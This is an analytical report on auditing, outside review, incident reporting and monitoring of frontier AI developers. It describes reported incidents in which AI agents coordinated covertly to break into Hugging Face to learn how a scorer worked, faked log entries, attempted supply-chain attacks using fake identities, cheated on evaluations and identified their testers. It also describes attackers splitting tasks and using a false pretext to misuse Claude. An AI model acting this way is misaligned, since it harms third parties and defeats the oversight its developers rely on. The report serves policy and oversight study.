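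Safety evidence often contains trade secrets. For example, an evaluator might conclude that AI has greatly accelerated a company's research, and the best evidence might be a description of a new training method the AI helped invent. Publishing that description would let readers check the conclusion, but it would also give competitors the method.

METR faced this problem with Anthropic. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development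 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger.

That defence is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because Anthropic removed the evidence they would need. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead, so METR's independence matters more the more Anthropic redacts.

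OpenAI's terms contain similar compromises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable.

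Developers can also exert control over an audit through the timing of publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible if the report describes a security hole that criminals could use. But a company could use an open-ended delay to withhold a damaging report until after a product launch, so the contract should set a date after which the evaluator may publish regardless.

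In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A contract can grant all three, but the developer can offer worse terms in the next one. One contract that Reuters saw let a company block the publication of confidential information.

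A law could protect auditors' independence more firmly by requiring that the full report go to someone other than the company's management. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can overrule managers but still belongs to the same organisation. The FRONTIER Act would give officials the full report, but Illinois does not guarantee this, so in the first compulsory audits officials there may have to rely on the auditor's honesty, as everyone else does.

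## What have outside reviews of frontier developers found so far?

No compute threshold has yet triggered an audit of a developer. The nearest evidence comes from outsiders who investigated an incident, tested a model or reviewed a developer's argument that its models were safe, mostly at the developer's invitation. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as the peak of current practice. Some reviews since then have gone deeper, but each covered one incident, one model or one kind of risk.

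### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack that month. According to the news site The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

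OpenAI then invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and, in unusual detail, the terms they worked under. Goyal and colleagues describe their investigation as the only external one of the break-in.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

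- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were good enough. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but the researchers could describe the terms they worked under and say whether the redactions had removed anything important.

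They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual filters against cyber misuse.

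The benchmark paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the required proof for any task. They held back from using this method because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof in the wrong way.

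METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to find answers. OpenAI had apparently not switched on the check for cheating that the agents expected, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

This gives OpenAI a broader problem to fix, because agents that try to deceive the scorer could cause trouble in any test with automatic marking. If the agents had only been trying to get answers, storing the answers more securely might have solved much of the problem. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway.

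The findings on concealment also matter for auditors because they show that AI agents can falsify automatic logs. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained records the agents had faked, for example by making a command appear to return something it hadn't. All the fakes the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers acknowledged that they might have missed better ones.

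### What six days could and could not establish

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way helps to reconstruct an attack but does not reliably show how typical the attackers were. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

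The researchers then checked whether the data were complete, as an auditor might, by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had insisted on the original two days, the public would have had a much less reliable report. A law that requires an audit would need to guarantee this kind of follow-up, because the next developer may be less forthcoming.

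Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, working as AI agents, did much of the analysis. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

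They also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out testing how the model would behave in other circumstances.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise the company's systems after July 13. The researchers therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An auditor would probably have started by asking who knew about the message boards in May and what they did about them.

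It is hard to separate what the outside researchers added from what OpenAI would have found alone. The company already knew about the break-in, was still investigating it, and drew on the researchers' work for its own report. Their clearest contribution was an independent public account of the agents' motives, cooperation and attempts at concealment. They described the account's weaknesses in enough detail for readers to judge it. Unlike a compliance auditor, they did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

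### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) published a review of this argument in May, drawing partly on unpublished material from Anthropic. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had established it.

Several of METR's objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its wording may have influenced the results. METR also knew from its own research that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which could matter in a small survey. With 20 participants, for example, one answer would be worth five percentage points.

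Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap. The company had concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research, but a model might speed up research dramatically well before that point, which could also be dangerous.

If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That lack is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. METR's own tests were more useful because they did not depend on Anthropic's account.

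Anthropic had already done the analysis and probably reached the right answer. METR showed that the evidence for it was poor and identified a specific error. METR published one review of the original report and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what had changed. A compliance auditor might have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic had written and published a risk report.

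The review also came out about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so if METR had found that the model was dangerous, customers would already have had it.

This was one of a series. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and another, on Opus 4.6, in March 2026. That month it also published the results of attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Another review followed in November 2026. Repeated reviews let METR build knowledge of the company that a new auditor would lack. But the reviews depend on one small organisation, and a second reviewer might notice different weaknesses.

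### One reviewer, four companies

A developer cannot easily tell whether its problems are unusual, because it doesn't see its competitors' unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. Its reviewers could also read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcements.

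Reviewers examined whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge. Agents would need the ability, a motive and an opportunity to do this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

"Plausibly" leaves a lot of room for doubt, and METR did not claim to have caught agents doing this. It published the report in May, and in July OpenAI's agents spent days cooperating on a project that nobody had given them. OpenAI had started the runs itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but it suggests that METR was worried about the right kind of problem.

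The warning did not prevent the break-in, and no company was legally required to respond to it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to respond to such warnings.

Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR said that redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report.

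The exercise differed from an audit mainly in scope. It covered agents that might deliberately cause harm within a company, but not risks such as biological misuse. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the report provides no evidence about developers that would refuse to take part.

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

A developer and an outsider can form very different impressions of the same model, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. In simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

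*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the exact numbers. Astra received 34 serious flags, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. But even in OpenAI's own data, one kind of misbehaviour had become more common. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

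The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Astra before its release to see whether it would attempt a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) without being asked and against targets outside its task. AISI used a simulated environment and switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks reached no real software or people.

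These results are compatible because OpenAI's simulation used everyday coding tasks, whereas AISI set up a situation in which an attack was a tempting way to succeed. A model can become more reliable in ordinary work and also more likely to do something drastic in an unusual situation. The 29.2% figure does not describe what ordinary customers should expect, since AISI had removed a safeguard that the public version has.

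AISI contributed by choosing a test in which the newer model did worse. An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI had run its planned alignment tests and reported them accurately would have had no reason to look for this result. However, AISI did not publish it until September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations.

Outside tests can also support a developer's conclusion. OpenAI had classified Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capabilities, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, reports that Astra was clearly more capable than Sol. Irregular gave both models realistic targets with no planted flaws, and Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had not. However, Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any of the most difficult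 ones.

### When a model cheats on the test

METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half of the time. In June 2026, METR published a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model had cheated.

The figure was about 24 times as high when cheated tasks were counted as successes rather than failures. Neither choice is obviously right. Cheating does not show that the model can do the work honestly, but finding an unexpected way around a test may show the skills that worry a security team. METR did not consider the figures robust.

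If a developer's framework required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, whether the model needed them would depend on how cheating was treated.

The problem affects more than one model. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that results change when testers let an agent use more computation, so an outsider with a small budget may underestimate a model's capabilities.

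Models may also work out who is testing them. In April AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside a sealed test environment and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this was no longer visible in newer ones.

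Tests of safeguards are easier to interpret when the attack succeeds, because it gives the developer a specific weakness to fix. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, against the best-defended AI systems. Its researchers have also attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own agents. This work would count as evidence about a release only if an audit report added which weaknesses the developer fixed and whether it fixed them before customers got the model.

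### Outside tests that reached real people

Outside testing can cause harm as well as uncover it. On July 25, 2026, AISI began an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

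AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions in which agents went beyond the simulation and targeted real people or organisations. They occurred in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several made-up identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

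The runs were not independent, so the table's figure of about 21% for Mythos 5 is not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves. Most of Mythos 5's actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. Sol's actions were connected too. According to OpenAI (2026), it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

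AISI's own decisions contributed to the incident. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task by the intended route. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. AISI also admitted it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

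AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. The behaviour had by then gone on for up to three days because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after discovering the problem, and both published accounts the next day.

In the second incident that OpenAI disclosed that day, a model did reach a working website. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one exercise, the target's invented name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the simulation, and used credentials it found there. Irregular paused the tests, had the affected parties notified, and found no impact beyond the site's own data.

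OpenAI learned of both incidents from the testers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described them as part of a growing series of similar disclosures. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment.

Anthropic has described four incidents of this kind, all in evaluations built by a single partner. In these too, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outside auditor could not do a search nearly this large by hand, but this one relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Anthropic's own models.

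These incidents are a weak argument against outside scrutiny in general, since the much larger attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing. They are a better reason to decide carefully who may run a powerful model with its safeguards off, because each additional tester is another place where a configuration error can put such a model on the open internet. If ten organisations each had an independent 2% chance of a serious error in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

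The danger also depends on the kind of audit. An assessor who tests whether Lakeshore's model can hack might accidentally attack a stranger's website, which couldn't happen to an auditor who reads Lakeshore's approval records and interviews its staff. The assessor would therefore need secure facilities as well as technical skill. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would create this risk much more often than the Illinois compliance audit.

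OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and sets the conditions for stopping a test. AISI decided to require a specific justification for internet access, monitor evaluations in real time and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently.

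## What can monitoring after release catch?

AISI was slow to notice its agents' attacks because nobody was watching the runs. A developer that sells a model instead has far too much to watch, because millions of people may use the model every day and the company has to find the few who mean harm.

### How a developer watches a released model

Most monitoring starts with an automated classifier that scores each exchange and can block it or flag it for review. Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

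Suppose Lakeshore's model handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are serious attempts at misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations would flag 95 attempts and about 100,000 harmless conversations. Lakeshore could have a larger model check every flag. If that model dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the flagged attempts, staff would have about 1,100 conversations to read each day, including about 86 of the 100 attempts, and would not see the other 14 or so.

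Staff then investigate accounts instead of single conversations. A request to check which of a company's computers accept outside connections is ordinary work for a network engineer, but it looks suspicious if the same account has asked this about 30 unrelated organisations. Investigators can also link accounts through payment details, internet addresses or near-identical prompts, so they may catch someone who has split the work of writing an attack program across several conversations. The developer can close the accounts, warn the victims and add the pattern to its automated checks.

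Users, researchers and victims notice things that the developer doesn't. In California, both developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a portal, which the Governor's Office of Emergency Services describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report from the public can reach officials even if the developer is unaware of the incident or would rather not disclose it. But an outsider usually sees only one odd conversation or one damaged server, and may not know which model was involved.

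The model also changes after release, so the developer has to repeat its tests. Lakeshore's model broke into 15 of the 20 practice networks before release. If it breaks into 17 after an update, the rise could easily be luck, because at a 75% success rate the score typically varies by about two networks from one round to the next. With ten attempts at each network, a rise from 75% to 85% would be much harder to attribute to luck. The Illinois General Assembly requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but the developer describes in its own framework when a change is big enough to count.

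### An espionage campaign found by watching accounts

The best-known success of this kind of monitoring is a case Anthropic reported in November 2025. In mid-September the company noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

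Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm.

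Claude's safeguards had let the individual tasks through, so detecting the attack required looking at the operation as a whole. Tests before release might have shown that the model could do each task, but not that this group would use it against these targets. Of threat modelling, audits and monitoring, only monitoring could have identified the attackers.

However, Anthropic found the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and the case does not show how many similar campaigns the company missed. Hacking is also a favourable case for monitoring, because attackers have to keep returning to the model, which gives the developer repeated chances to notice them.

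### What a developer must report

Anthropic chose to publish its findings. State laws now require reports of some incidents, and their definitions decide which ones. The text of the California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
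- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour

Illinois uses the same list, and New York's amended Act includes the same clause on deception (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

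Three of the four kinds therefore require that someone has been hurt or that enormous damage has occurred. If thieves copy Lakeshore's weights and nobody is injured, Lakeshore does not have to report the theft to any of the three states. If someone uses the stolen model six months later in an attack that injures a hospital patient, Lakeshore must then report the theft, but the thieves may already have passed copies to many other people.

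The espionage campaign would probably not have been reportable either, since Anthropic described no injuries and no damage near $1 billion. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold.

New York's legislature originally passed a much broader definition. The New York State Senate bill covered several kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including autonomous behaviour by a model. The National Law Review also lists theft or escape of weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorised use. Under the original definition, Lakeshore would probably have had to report Monday's theft within 72 hours. In 2026 the legislature repealed the article and replaced it with the current one.

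A broader definition of a reportable incident would give officials more reports to read. If ten developers each reported 20 events a week, a state office would receive more than 10,000 reports a year, and most would be trivial. *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as one of California's important early choices, but also says the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A sensible middle course would be to add weight theft and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems to the definition, whether or not anyone is hurt. Both should be rare enough for officials to examine each case.

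California may move in this direction. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how the law could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published its recommendations for AI safety legislation on November 18 (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). The definition is in the statute, so the recommendations do not change it.

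### Deadlines

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| When time starts | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved |
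| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The start of the reporting period can matter as much as its length. Suppose Lakeshore's engineers find logs on May 1 that strongly suggest their model has been deceiving them in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, and they confirm it on May 10. In Illinois, the 72 hours would probably start on May 1, so the report would be due on May 4. In California, Lakeshore could argue that it discovered the incident only on May 10, which would give it until May 25. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) prevents this argument by starting the 72 hours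 at either a determination or a reasonable belief.

The 24-hour rule applies only when an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk. The theft of a model that might soon kill someone, but has not yet hurt anyone, would not trigger the rule unless another clause of the definition applied. When the rule does apply, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, and not just the office that collects incident reports.

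The EU's definition of a serious incident covers a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that have signed the code of practice must send an initial report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so Lakeshore would have to report Monday's theft by Saturday if it had signed.

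The reporting duty in Illinois covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. The start-up in the earlier example, which had a frontier model but little revenue, would have to report an incident but would not face that penalty if it didn't.

The public will see little of what developers report. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws and will publish an anonymised, combined summary each year or send one to lawmakers. California's summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. With so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to avoid identifying a company. But even a bare count would be useful, since a total of zero for 2026 would be strong evidence that the definition of a reportable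 incident is too narrow.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September. Goyal and colleagues attribute a breach of Australian government websites and the Hugging Face break-in to autonomous OpenAI agents.

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second of these delays. A 72-hour deadline would have started running when OpenAI had good reason to believe something had happened, and at least a month had passed by then. State laws also set no minimum for how hard a developer must look for incidents, and a developer that looks harder will have more to report. Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but a developer with weak monitoring can discover an incident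 late and still report it on time.

The US state laws would not have required a report unless the access had led to injury, enormous damage or the kind of deception described in the fourth clause. Their reporting sections also do not require a developer to tell the victim. Lakeshore could therefore meet every deadline by informing officials in Illinois, without telling the hospital or foreign agency whose system its model had entered. The victim of a break-in often needs the information most urgently, because it has to change passwords and find out what the intruder read.

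In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that California require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. This duty would cover the time before discovery, which deadlines cannot do. It would still need a minimum standard, or a company could comply by checking a few logs once a month.

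### What monitoring cannot do

Automated filters can stop a dangerous exchange before it does harm, but only if they detect it. Otherwise the developer has to wait for a pattern to appear, and by then someone has begun to act. How much this delay matters depends on the threat. A hacker who loses access halfway through an operation may have to abandon it, but a novice who gets good advice on a laboratory problem in one afternoon keeps that advice after the company closes the account, and may work offline for months without anyone having another chance to notice. When a single success could kill thousands of people, finding the culprit afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing access to the capability.

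A ban also works only on the developer's own service. An attacker can return with a new name and payment card or move to a competitor's model. Developers can reduce this evasion by sharing what they learn with one another, as banks do about fraud.

Monitoring fails almost completely once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see conversations or close accounts. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests. If Lakeshore discovered a dangerous capability a month after publishing the weights, it could remove the file from its website, but not from the thousands of computers that already held a copy. Every state's reporting duty would still apply, but Lakeshore would probably learn of incidents from the news. Nearly all the protection for such a model has to come before release, from threat modelling,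 testing and the decision whether to publish.

Internal use is a different kind of gap, because the developer could monitor it but may not. Lakeshore's engineers used their new model for two months before customers did, and a system built to catch suspicious customers would not have covered the engineers or any agents they ran. State laws partly address this, since the definition of a critical safety incident applies to internal use and large developers send the state regular summaries of their assessments of its risks. But those summaries describe what the company expects to go wrong, and may contain nothing about what its agents did last week, which can be learned only if someone checks the logs.

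### How monitoring can keep an audit current

An auditor can use the evidence that monitoring produces, but should also test the monitoring itself. For example, the auditor can open accounts that imitate misuse without telling the team that handles the flags. If Lakeshore's auditor ran 50 such accounts and the company caught 31, its true detection rate for that kind of misuse would probably be between half and three-quarters. The auditor could not learn this from a written policy describing the monitoring.

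Monitoring can also show when an audit is out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the assumptions on which it depends, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Lakeshore's audit report of April 2029 might look like this:

| Finding | Conditions | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards resist known jailbreaks | Same model, filters and tools as in the test | An update that lets the model run code on outside computers |
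| The company's monitoring detects misbehaviour by its agents | The monitoring covers all agents, and no agent has evaded it | The deception that staff discover in July |
| The safety team has the power to delay a release | Same reporting lines and senior staff | A reorganisation that puts the team under the head of sales |

Each finding would then expire separately. The discovery in July would invalidate the second finding but leave the third intact, so the auditor could return in August to examine the monitoring without repeating the whole audit. Under Illinois's annual schedule, the public could keep relying on the April report until early 2030. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to the proposal because it has a seven-day rule for findings that no longer hold.

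The developer will usually be the first to know that a condition has failed. If it alone decides whether to tell the auditor, it can keep a favourable finding in force by describing a major change as routine maintenance. The automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose would help with technical changes. A tool that compared the current settings each day with those in the audit would detect the new code-running feature without relying on anyone's judgement. It would not detect that a safety team had lost its influence, and the auditor would need contacts among the staff to learn of that.

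Choosing what triggers an extra review raises the same difficulty as the reporting laws. If only a statutory critical safety incident counted, Monday's theft of weights would not trigger a review, and Lakeshore's security finding would stand even though it was no longer true. Reviewing every update would mean 52 reviews a year for a company that changed its model weekly, and there are not enough auditors for that. A workable rule might require a full review after any theft of weights or unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and a short check of the affected findings after a major update. The contract or the law should list these events in advance, because a developer in the middle of an incident has a strong incentive to argue that it was a small one.

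## What do mandatory audits gain and cost compared with self-assessment?

Even an audit that stays up to date is worth paying for only if it uncovers problems the developer would not have found or admitted alone. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to do this because self-assessment has gone badly in other industries. How much an audit adds depends heavily on whether the auditor and the developer overlook different problems.

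### When a second check helps

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Lakeshore has 100 serious flaws in its models and procedures over several years. Its own staff miss 20% of them. The auditor misses 30% of the flaws within its remit, which is the set of matters the law or the contract tells it to examine. Let s be the share of Lakeshore's misses that lie outside that remit, where the auditor cannot find them. The share of all flaws that both miss is then

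0.20 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.30]

If all 20 flaws that Lakeshore missed are within the auditor's remit, s is 0 and the auditor misses 6 of them, so the joint miss rate is 6%. If s is 0.5, ten of the flaws are outside the remit and the auditor misses three of the other ten, so the joint miss rate is 13%. If s is 1, the auditor finds none of the 20 even if its work is excellent, and the rate stays at 20%.

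Widening the audit's remit can lower the joint rate more than using a better auditor. With s at 0.5, an auditor who missed only 10% of the flaws within the remit would lower the joint rate from 13% to 11%. Keeping the original auditor but widening the remit enough to bring s down to 0.2 would lower it to about 9%.

This is why an audit against the developer's own framework may add little. Lakeshore's staff wrote the framework, so they probably know when a test is late or a signature is missing. They are less likely to notice that they have set a threshold too high or left out a threat, since they would presumably have corrected a mistake they had noticed. A compliance auditor has no mandate to correct such mistakes. If they make up 80% of what Lakeshore misses, even a perfect compliance auditor would leave 16 of the 100 undiscovered.

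The auditor may also miss more than 30% of the flaws that got past Lakeshore. Those flaws are likely to be harder to see, and an auditor who reruns the company's tests, or uses the same AI model to read the logs, may be misled in the same way as the company. If the auditor missed 60% of them, the joint rate with s at 0.5 would be 16%.

However, the formula assumes that Lakeshore is honestly looking for its flaws. Managers sometimes know of lapses they would rather hide, often the kind that a compliance audit covers, such as a skipped test or an approval given after the release. An outsider with access to the records could do a great deal to reveal such lapses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence, as of December 2025, that outside checks covered company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks.

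Nobody has measured these miss rates for frontier developers, so the example can show only what the benefit depends on.

### Money, staff time and delay

The audit fee is probably the smallest cost. The $1 million assumed earlier is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's revenue, and 0.002% for a company that earns $50 billion.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told Illinois legislators that compliance costs would hurt start-ups most and that frontier development would move to other states. The first objection hardly applies to the audit, because companies with $500 million or less in annual revenue are exempt. Moving may not help developers much either. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with European privacy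 law.

The loss of staff time is a more serious drawback, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often those who do the safety work. If Lakeshore had 25 safety staff and each spent two weeks a year on the audit, it would lose about one person-year of threat modelling and testing.

US financial auditing is a useful precedent. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies must assess their own controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Compliance at first cost companies far more than regulators had predicted, partly because auditors tested and documented controls in great detail. In 2007 regulators told auditors, through a new standard, to concentrate on the areas where a serious error was most likely. Three years later Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed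 companies from the outside check.

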